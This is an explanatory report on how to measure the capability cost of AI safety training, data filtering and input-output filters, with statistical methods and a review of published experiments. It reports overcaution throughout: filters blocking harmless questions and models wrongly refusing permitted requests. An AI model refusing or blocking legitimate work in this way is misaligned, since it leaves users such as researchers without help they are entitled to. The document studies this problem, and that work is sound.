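An ordinary mathematics test can show whether safety training weakened a model's mathematics. But it contains almost nothing that would trigger a safety filter, so it will miss a filter that blocks half of all harmless questions about infectious disease. Yoon and colleagues therefore used over-refusal tests, which consist of harmless requests that look dangerous, but these greatly exaggerate how often a typical user would meet a refusal.

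To estimate the effect on users, a developer has to weight the results by how people use the model. Anthropic told Artificial Analysis that Fable 5 switched to its fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch in about 8% of its own tasks, mostly science questions. The average also doesn't show which users are most affected, since a biologist may see a fallback every day while a programmer never sees one.

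A model can answer correctly but leave out useful detail, which counting refusals and wrong answers won't detect. To catch such cases, Yoon and colleagues had another AI model compare pairs of answers and choose the more helpful one. On two of their three tests, its choices revealed a loss that mostly didn't show up in the refusal rates.

Their measure of lost capability has a flaw, though. It is the share of comparisons that the model without safety training wins, and two identical models would each win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. The twins' average of 42% for languages other than English therefore doesn't by itself show any loss. Subtracting the share that the safer model wins would fix this.

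*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a judge to sort answers to harmless requests into four classes: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal and full refusal. It counts the first two as acceptable. This is reasonable for measuring over-refusal, but a model whose answers were all compliant but unhelpful would get a perfect score.

### How many questions a test needs

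A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask, so two equally good models will rarely get the same score. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get about 80% right. If the analyst treats the two scores as independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 3.5 points

A measured loss of 1.5 points could then easily be chance. The analyst can do better by pairing, which means comparing the two models question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If the models disagree on 10% of the questions, the margin becomes:

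1.96 × √(0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 2 points

Pairing requires no extra testing when both models take the same test, but the analyst needs each model's result on every question. A reader who has only the two published percentages has to use the wider margin of error.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple test for whether a model has lost ability. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. Suppose there are 100 such questions in a 1,000-question test, and the comparison model is right on 60 and the safer model on 40. The safer model then scores 2 percentage points lower overall. If the models were equally good, a split at least this bad for the safer model would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

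Kübler and colleagues developed their test for methods that make models cheaper to run, such as storing parameters with fewer digits, but it works for any change to a model. In their experiments, most of the altered models disagreed with the original on between 3% and 13% of questions, so a disagreement rate of 10% is plausible for a safety intervention that changes a model only slightly.

Before running a test, a developer should work out how large a loss it could detect. For a paired comparison, the number of questions needed is roughly:

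questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × disagreement rate / loss²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of the given size (80% power). With 10% disagreement, detecting a 1-point loss takes about 7,840 questions. The table gives illustrative results for other cases.

| Disagreement rate | Loss of 0.5 points | Loss of 1 point | Loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
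| **3%** | 9,400 questions | 2,400 | 590 |
| **10%** | 31,400 | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| **20%** | 62,700 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many questions. Many popular tests are far too short to detect small losses. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and HumanEval, a programming test, has 164.

Asking each question several times can help a test detect smaller losses, because models often give different answers to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test with 198 questions, where averaging ten answers to each question lowers the smallest loss that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps less and less, because the test still has only 198 questions.

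Averaging several attempts at each task helps more when the models are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, much as a model with safety measures and its counterpart without them would be. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from random variation in the answers. Averaging 36 attempts at each task would let an analyst detect differences about a quarter as large as with one attempt. It would also cost 36 times as much, which is a lot when one attempt can take an hour.

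Analysts can also make the margin too narrow by treating related questions as independent. The mathematics test MGSM, for example, has 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. Miller found that the true standard error, from which analysts calculate the margin, was nearly twice the figure they would get by assuming independence. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times that figure. Jerry Kaplan cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a reported margin of 2 points should be 4.

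*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Running many tests

If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" loss even if the intervention did nothing. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The correction only works if the developer includes every test it ran, not just the ones it wants to publish.

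Combining all the questions into one test avoids the problem but can hide a loss in a single subject. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA score fell sharply. Many safety interventions target biology or cybersecurity, so a developer should decide in advance to test those fields separately.

Kübler and colleagues offer a pooled statistical test, which is best at finding a small loss across many subjects. They also offer one that measures the largest drop on any single benchmark and adjusts for the number of benchmarks.

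### Differences between training runs

A large test can establish that one model is worse than another without showing that the safety intervention is responsible, because training involves chance. Developers start many runs from random numbers, called seeds, and present the data in random order, so two runs with different seeds produce slightly different models even if the developer changes nothing else.

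Suppose that a new seed typically moves a model's score by 0.5 points in either direction. The difference between one safer model and one twin then has a 95% margin of about 1.4 points from seed variation alone. The developer can reduce this margin only by training more pairs, not by adding questions. Four pairs would halve it to 0.7 points.

Training four pairs of frontier models, with and without the intervention, isn't feasible if the intervention acts during pretraining. A developer can instead measure how much results vary between runs of small models and assume that large models vary about as much, or repeat only the safety training with several seeds. Some interventions take so little compute that developers have little excuse for doing only one run. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which tests small additions that steer a finished model's behavior, reports losses in coding and tool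 use, with the caveat that they varied with the seed.

Even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answers. Kübler and colleagues reran one Llama model on the same or different hardware and software, with random sampling turned off. Tiny rounding differences changed the result on 1.3–2.8% of questions, although the overall score moved by no more than 0.14 points. A developer should run the original model twice in this way before testing the safer one, because any large difference between the two runs points to a fault in the test.

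### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that the test barely distinguishes them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used tests that found high or very high saturation in 29. A safety intervention can noticeably weaken a model without affecting its score on such a test, because the weakened model can still answer most of the questions easily.

On the S-shaped curve that researchers commonly use to relate ability to scores, a small loss of ability near a score of 95% lowers the score by only about a fifth as much as it would near 50%. Chance differences also shrink, but by less, so the analyst needs roughly five times as many questions to detect the loss. A test on which both models score near zero has the same weakness.

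Contamination can also hide a loss of capability. If both models saw the test questions during training, they may recall the answers even if one has become worse at working them out.

A developer can choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the comparison model. Kübler and colleagues had a Llama model answer the 12,000 questions of a broad knowledge test ten times each. Almost half of the questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions included more than 85% of those on which two altered versions of the model later disagreed with the original, so the smaller test was nearly as informative with about half as many questions. But the loss in points looks larger on a smaller test. If half of the questions are left out, a loss of 1 point on the full test becomes about 2, so the developer has to convert the result back before reporting it.

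### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean no cost

Suppose a developer tests its safer model on 1,000 questions, measures a loss of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 2 points, and reports that safety training had no significant effect. The statement is true, but the result is compatible with anything from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 2.5. The developer would have been even more likely to find "no significant difference" with fewer questions, so a developer that wants this result has a reason to use fewer.

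Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses the largest loss it would consider unimportant, such as 1 point, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. In the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, it calculates a 90% confidence interval around the measured difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1.

With 1,000 questions and 10% disagreement, the 90% interval extends 1.6 points on each side, so the developer can't show equivalence within 1 point whatever the result. It needs at least 2,700 questions to have any chance, and about 8,560 to have an 80% chance when the true difference is zero. Showing equivalence thus takes slightly more questions than detecting a 1-point loss. A developer that only wants to rule out a loss needs about 6,180 for the same 80% chance.

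In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) applied this method to ways of making models cheaper to run and proposed using it for safety filters too. A judge rated answers on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set the bound at 0.3 rating points before generating any answers. To check the method, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unmodified model, where the true difference must be zero. The measured difference was 0.05 points, well within the margin of error.

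A loss can be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. Using about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues found a loss of 0.3 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stores some of its working memory less precisely. The 90% interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the loss is probably real, but the model would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 1 point.

The method's weak point is the choice of bound. A developer could set it at 5 points and declare nearly every intervention harmless. Setting the bound before the test prevents the developer from adjusting it to fit the result, but readers still have to judge whether it was strict enough.

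### Converting points into compute

Whether a loss of 1.5 points is large depends on the test. One way to judge is to ask how much less training compute would have produced the same drop. Suppose that tenfold compute adds 10 points to the score. Then:

share of compute that remains = 10^(−loss / points per tenfold compute)

A loss of 1.5 points is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by 10^(−1.5/10), or about 0.71. The model with the safety intervention therefore performs like one trained with about 29% less compute. The table shows the reduction in compute that would cause each loss. All of these numbers are illustrative.

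| Points gained from tenfold compute | Loss of 0.5 points | Loss of 1.5 points | Loss of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 21% less compute | 50% less | 75% less |
| **10** | 11% less | 29% less | 50% less |
| **20** | 6% less | 16% less | 29% less |

The conversion makes the stakes easier to understand. A loss of 1.5 points sounds much less serious than the same loss expressed as 29% of the compute for a billion-dollar training run. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, ordinary progress would make up for the loss in about ten weeks.

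Expressing a score difference as training compute also helps in choosing a bound for an equivalence test. If tenfold compute adds 10 points, a bound of 1 point allows a loss equivalent to cutting training compute by 21%, which a company might consider important.

A developer can measure how much extra compute raises a test score by training models of several sizes with the same recipe and testing them all. The result applies only to that test and that range of scores. Near the top of a saturated test, tenfold compute may add only 2 points, so losing half a point would be equivalent to training with 44% less compute. The result can also change with a different recipe, especially if much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

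Errors in the measured loss also carry over to the compute equivalent. If the loss is 1.5 points with a margin of error of 2 points, the equivalent ranges from 12% more compute to 55% less. Publishing only the middle figure of 29% less would suggest far more precision than the test provides.

Points lost to refusals shouldn't go into this calculation, since a larger training run wouldn't stop a filter from blocking a question. In the earlier illustration, only the fall from 80% to 79.5% on answered questions reflects weaker ability, and it equals about 11% of the compute. Converting the whole 1.89 points would give 35% and greatly overstate how much the intervention weakened the model.

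### Costs that accuracy misses

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Two models can have the same accuracy while one gives its wrong answers with far too much confidence. To measure calibration, testers group answers by the model's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. A doctor who uses the model to decide which cases need a second opinion might care more about calibration than a percentage point of accuracy.

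Safety interventions can also change how often a model answers "I don't know." Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score is slightly lower when wrong answers are penalized, but a test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement. Conversely, a safety intervention that makes a model more cautious could look like a loss of knowledge on such a test.

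Small losses can add up over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a safety measure that lowers the success rate of each step from 99.5% to 99.4% lowers the chance of completing the task from 61% to 55%. A filter that wrongly stops one harmless step in a thousand would interrupt nearly 10% of such tasks. A test of short questions wouldn't reveal this effect, though it may be smaller in practice because agents can often notice and correct mistakes.

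Interruptions also make long tasks hard to score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5's filters sometimes switched the work to Opus 4.8 partway through. DeepLearning.AI's article reports a success rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The gap doesn't measure the harm from switching, because the filters didn't interrupt tasks at random, and the interrupted tasks may have been harder anyway. Running those tasks again with the filters off would show how much switching lowered the success rate.

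Speed and price are easier to measure, but changes in them are easy to attribute to the wrong cause. Filters that check each input and output add delay, as Sun and colleagues note, and a model may write longer reasoning after safety training. If it needs 20% more tokens to reach the same accuracy, customers pay about 20% more for the output. Comparing the model before and after safety training with the same limit on tokens would show this difference as a lower score.

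To measure how safeguards affect efficiency, the developer would have to compare the average time and expense of a completed task with the safeguards on and off. Prices of different models don't isolate this effect. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 when it came out, but Artificial Analysis suspects that it is also a larger model, which could explain the higher price.

Some safeguards impose conditions on customers that test scores don't reflect. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation under this rule because it didn't want to hand over its secret questions. A hospital or law firm with confidential records might also have to refuse these terms, and then it couldn't use the model at all.

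## What experiments show about safety training

Researchers have measured effects of safety training that range from gains in capability to losses of more than 40 percentage points on a single test. Much of this variation comes from differences in training methods and tests. Some of the largest losses appeared when researchers trained a finished reasoning model only on refusals of harmful requests.

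### Early results, 2021–2023

The first experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used much weaker models and trained them to be helpful as well as safe. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues found that modest interventions to make a model helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 more heavily and did find losses in performance.

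In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. Contractors preferred the finished InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but a version trained with only these three steps did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

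| Test | GPT-3 | After the three steps | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD v2** (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| **DROP** (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| **French-to-English translation** | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| **HellaSwag** (choosing how a description continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| **RTE** (whether a statement follows from a passage) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

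For the last column, Ouyang and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with more training at predicting pretraining text. This doubled the training time but recovered most of the losses. They also tried penalizing the model for departing from GPT-3's original predictions. Even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't fully restore the scores of a 1.3-billion-parameter version, and it made the model worse at producing preferred answers.

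The repair worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the repair raised it only to 15.2. Some of this loss may be due to style, because DROP's scoring compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer loses points.

A few weeks later, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the effect of this training on capabilities depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when prompts contained no solved examples and about the same when they did. The training also improved the programming ability of models already specialized in code.

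OpenAI's results don't fit this pattern. Before the repair, the largest InstructGPT model lost 17.8 points on SQuAD, while the two smaller ones lost 10 or 11. The largest also lost the most on DROP and translation. The two companies used different data and tests, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of its exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. But the model became much less well calibrated. On a subset of MMLU questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The similar exam scores don't rule out a loss of capability from safety training, since gains from learning to follow instructions could have offset it.

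### Large losses in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied several reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen model from Alibaba. Its main example, s1.1-32B, had become much better at mathematics and science through reasoning training but also answered far more harmful questions. This seems to be common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading reasoning models often have safety weaknesses comparable to or greater than those of other models.

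Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1 on each of two sets of about 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the set five times. In DirectRefusal, each answer was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the answers included long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
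| **Qwen, before reasoning training** | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **s1.1** | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **s1.1 with DirectRefusal** | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| **s1.1 with SafeChain** | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered scores by 30.9 points on average, which left the model worse than the original Qwen. SafeChain lowered scores by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the SafeChain model solved three fewer problems, which could be chance. It solved 21 fewer on MATH-500, which is less likely to be chance.

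Results for the other two models varied. After training on SafeChain, a reasoning model from DeepSeek answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related model had written the SafeChain reasoning, which made the text familiar to it.

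In one example, the model s1.1 was asked for a Spanish swear word and reasoned its way to the right one. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong, so the training failed to make it refuse and also made its answer less accurate.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because its main comparison doesn't include a copy of the model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short answers. Any narrow retraining might have done similar damage. Developers also don't have to keep the two stages fully separate. DeepSeek wrote that R1's final stage of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless while continuing to refine its reasoning.

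### Different tests, different answers

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, developed a way to adjust how strongly preference training affects a finished model. The model calculates two scores for each possible next token, one with the training and one without, and combines them:

combined score = *λ* × trained score + (1 − *λ*) × original score

At *λ* = 0 the training has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and at 2 the difference between the two scores doubles. The table shows the accuracy of two models at different values of *λ*. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

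| *λ* | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 82.22 | 71.39 | 56.37 | 57.01 | 59.78 |
| **0.5** | 77.75 | 70.80 | 57.26 | 60.05 | 59.80 |
| **1** | 72.71 | 70.37 | 58.44 | 60.65 | 59.91 |
| **2** | 65.50 | 69.31 | 61.05 | 54.74 | 60.01 |

At double strength, Qwen lost 16.7 points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on MMLU. Even at normal strength, a developer could truthfully report a loss of 9.5 points, a loss of 1 point or a gain of 2.1, depending on the test. The MMLU loss would be easy to overlook, since Ulurmak and Kurban warn that changing the prompt can shift scores by as much as the small gaps between models on saturated tests.

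The results on the two tests probably differ because MMLU requires a single choice among four options, while GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row. The program that scores GSM8K also has to find the final number in the model's text, so a change in writing style could explain part of the loss.

Llama's results were different. Its GSM8K score rose by 3.6 points at normal strength and fell below the starting point only at double strength. Its MMLU score barely changed. A result from one model family may therefore not hold for another, even with the same data and method.

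These figures reflect the choice of test more than any loss of capability from safety training. The training rewarded answers for being helpful and honest as well as harmless, and Zhu and colleagues trained only one added layer instead of the whole model.

### Protecting general skills during training

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by restricting how safety training can change a model. At each step, training calculates an update, which is a small change to every parameter. Their method also calculates which changes would most affect a few hundred examples of general skills, and removes that part from the safety update. With one protected direction, the rule is:

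adjusted update = *g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*

Here *g* is the safety update and *u* is the protected direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a model had only two parameters, the safety update was (3, 4) and the protected direction was (1, 0). The adjusted update would be (0, 4), which still improves safety but does not move the model along the protected direction. A real model has billions of parameters, so it can still learn in many other directions when one or two are protected. The protection is approximate because the important directions change as the model changes. The method therefore has to recalculate them every few steps.

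Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples. The table shows Qwen's results after two stages of training, first to imitate safe answers and then to learn from pairs of better and worse ones. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well it follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training method | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
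|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (starting model)** | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| **Ordinary safety training** | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| **Averaging the parameters with the starting model's** | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 |
| **Training only a small set of added parameters** | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| **Mixing in 10,000 general examples** | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
| **Restricting the updates** | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

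Ordinary safety training lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, by 12.4 points and the MMLU score by 1.4. Restricting the updates restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following without weakening safety, but the MMLU score was 1.5 points lower than with ordinary training. Two other methods, averaging and mixing in general data, protected some skills but improved safety less. In one Llama experiment, mixing left the StrongREJECT score at 57.3, almost the same as the 56.6 before any safety training.

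The paper's headline result exaggerates the benefit. Sun and colleagues report that their method raised Qwen's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. These figures average the relative changes on ten tests, four of them safety tests. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement come from SimpleQA, where the model answered 0.5% of questions correctly after ordinary training and 3.0% with the restriction. Both scores are close to zero, so a small absolute difference produces a large relative one. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests. The IFEval result is better evidence for their method than the average is.

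The restriction also makes training slower. The first stage took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training, 2 hours 56 minutes with the restriction, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

Other researchers want to change the training examples or freeze part of the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a dataset designed to bring out the model's existing safety knowledge, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes teaching a model to reason about safety first, then using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on examples of moderate difficulty.

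### Safety training without a measured loss

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, found that safety training didn't lower a model's scores on three standard tests. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone else had retrained to comply with harmful requests, and trained it to be safer using 1,600 harmful prompts. The model wrote a draft, a critique and a revision. A judge model then assessed the answers with a checklist of 167 questions about harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. Each answer's base score was the lower of its harmlessness score and the average of its scores for all three, so helpfulness couldn't make up for harm.

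The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.1 points, and it did at least as well as before on tests of common sense and school science. It wrongly refused 0.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.8% and 6.5% for two versions that Dineen and colleagues trained with a standard method.

The checklist probably doesn't explain why the model didn't lose capability, because both of the other versions also improved on GSM8K, one of them by about as much. The starting model may have lost some ability when someone removed its refusals, and any further training might have restored it. The new model was also far from safe, since attacks from HarmBench, a collection of attempts to get around refusals, still succeeded 52% of the time. To get a much lower rate, a developer would have to train the model harder, which might reduce its capability.

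### Costs across languages

Safety training can disadvantage some users more than others. In their main comparison, Yoon and colleagues had an AI judge compare four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions whose refusals they had removed. They used 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. Safety training also prevented fewer unsafe answers in many of these languages than in English. Damage from removing the refusals probably doesn't explain the pattern, because on ordinary tests the effect of the removal in other languages differed from its effect in English by only 0.6 to 1.9 points on average.

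Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with the largest loss of capability in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training often failing to take effect in the other languages. A small loss of capability can therefore mean that the training left the model poorly protected.

The paper's twin models were also built from a Qwen3 model. The twin without safety training won 57.9% of the English comparisons but 39.5–43.8% in the other four languages the researchers could test. All of the safety examples were in English, so it makes sense that English answers changed most. But this controlled experiment doesn't confirm the paper's main claim that safety training hurts speakers of other languages more. The evidence for that claim comes from the models with their refusals removed.

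When both versions of a model answered a question, the judge's choice depended mostly on how much usable information each answer contained. Three native speakers checked about 100 pairs each in English, Korean and Chinese. They chose the same winner as the judge in 88–93% of the pairs that neither they nor the judge called a tie.

### What causes the losses

Researchers have proposed several reasons why safety training can make a model less capable, and more than one can apply to the same model. The training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or teach it to reason too briefly. The training data may be too narrow, so the model gets worse at whatever the data leaves out. The model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

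The evidence for overwriting is fairly strong. Training InstructGPT on its pretraining text again restored most of its scores, while a general penalty for changing its predictions did not. Sun and colleagues also found that the results depended on which skills they protected. In one experiment, protecting only truthfulness raised the SimpleQA score from 1.6% to 3.2% but lowered the IFEval score by 1.5 points. Protecting only helpfulness raised SimpleQA to just 1.9%. The number of parameters that training can change seems to matter less, since training only a small set of added parameters caused the largest losses in their table.

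Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of shorter reasoning in an experiment that used no safety data. They trained an added layer on short solutions to mathematics problems and used it to shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On MATH-500, cutting the average answer from 3,667 tokens to 2,291 lowered accuracy only from 87.8% to 86.4%. Cutting it to 440 tokens lowered accuracy to 70.4%. On the harder AIME problems, the same setting reduced accuracy from 51.7% to 11.3%.

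A model that nearly stops reasoning can therefore lose a lot of ability, even if its training had nothing to do with safety. This could explain much of the damage from DirectRefusal, but probably not all of it. Huang's model lost 43 points on MATH-500, compared with 17 in Zhu's experiment, and ended up well below the original Qwen, which had never learned to reason at length. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* also cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. DirectRefusal may have done damage more because its reasoning was always the same than because it was short.

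There is mixed evidence that narrow data is the cause. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on single-question conversations. As they increased *λ* from 0 to 2, the model's score on first questions rose from 7.4 to 8.5 out of 10, but its score on follow-up questions fell from 7.0 to 5.6. When asked to list the car colors from a puzzle it had just solved, the model gave a history of popular car colors. When they first trained the model more on longer conversations, the follow-up score fell only from 7.2 to 7.1.

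However, training the whole model on the same single-question data raised the follow-up score to 7.8, so the narrow data hurt performance only when Zhu and colleagues trained just the added layer. Dineen and colleagues also used only harmful prompts and found no loss in mathematics.

Refusals that spread to harmless requests explain the loss on only some tests. In Yoon's comparison, the loss closely followed the refusal rate only on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look especially dangerous. Refusals also can't explain much of the loss on tests such as GSM8K, since math word problems rarely look dangerous. The low rate of wrong refusals in QA-LIGN suggests that developers can limit this spread by rewarding helpfulness during safety training.

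### How far results on small models carry over

None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here used a frontier model. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and most had 7 or 8 billion. If the capability loss from safety training shrinks steadily as models grow, as Bai's results suggest, these studies would overstate the loss for frontier models. But the largest InstructGPT model lost the most before its repair, and Sun and colleagues found no steady trend among small models. Ordinary safety training lowered IFEval scores by 5.4 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 points in one with 3 billion and 7.0 points in one with 7 billion.

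The researchers' training method is a better reason to doubt that the largest losses carry over to frontier models. Huang and colleagues trained a finished model on 1,000 safety examples and no other data. A frontier developer can mix safety examples with mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation, test many mixtures and discard those that damage the model, and it has a strong commercial reason to do so. OpenAI was already repairing such losses in 2022, with a much cruder method than developers have now.

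Safety measures could also reduce the capabilities of frontier models in ways that these experiments did not measure. Frontier developers need safeguards that withstand determined attackers, which is harder than achieving the refusal rates in most academic studies. Their customers use the models for long tasks, where small losses in capability add up, while most of the studies used short questions.

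The general lessons from small-model experiments probably apply to frontier models better than the numbers do. Training a model of any size on one thing can damage its performance on another, and the damage can be large on one test and undetectable on the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison is more relevant to the size of the loss in frontier models than any small-model experiment, even though it dates from 2023 and used only multiple-choice questions. Given its results, a carefully trained frontier model is unlikely to lose much on ordinary exams. But GPT-4's calibration got much worse, and the comparison didn't include long tasks.

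## What experiments show about data filtering and deployment safeguards

Safety training happens after a model has learned from its pretraining data. Developers can also intervene earlier, by removing hazardous text from that data or adding text about well-behaved AI systems, or later, by filtering the finished model's inputs and outputs. In experiments, data filtering has barely reduced scores on general tests, but those tests contain few of the specialist questions that a filter is most likely to affect.

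### How developers find hazardous documents

A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and running a large model over each one takes too much compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered their data in two steps. They used a Llama model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, and a simple text search flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove.

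The keyword list flagged 8.4% of the main dataset. In a test on labeled documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share is probably higher in ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer. In the higher-quality data for the last stage of pretraining, the keyword list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced that to 5.0%.

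In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's experiment with filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, was the best at classifying synthetic test documents. But when they used it to double-check the smaller classifier's choices, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. A filter's accuracy on labeled examples therefore does not reliably predict its effect, and developers have to train models to measure it.

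### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

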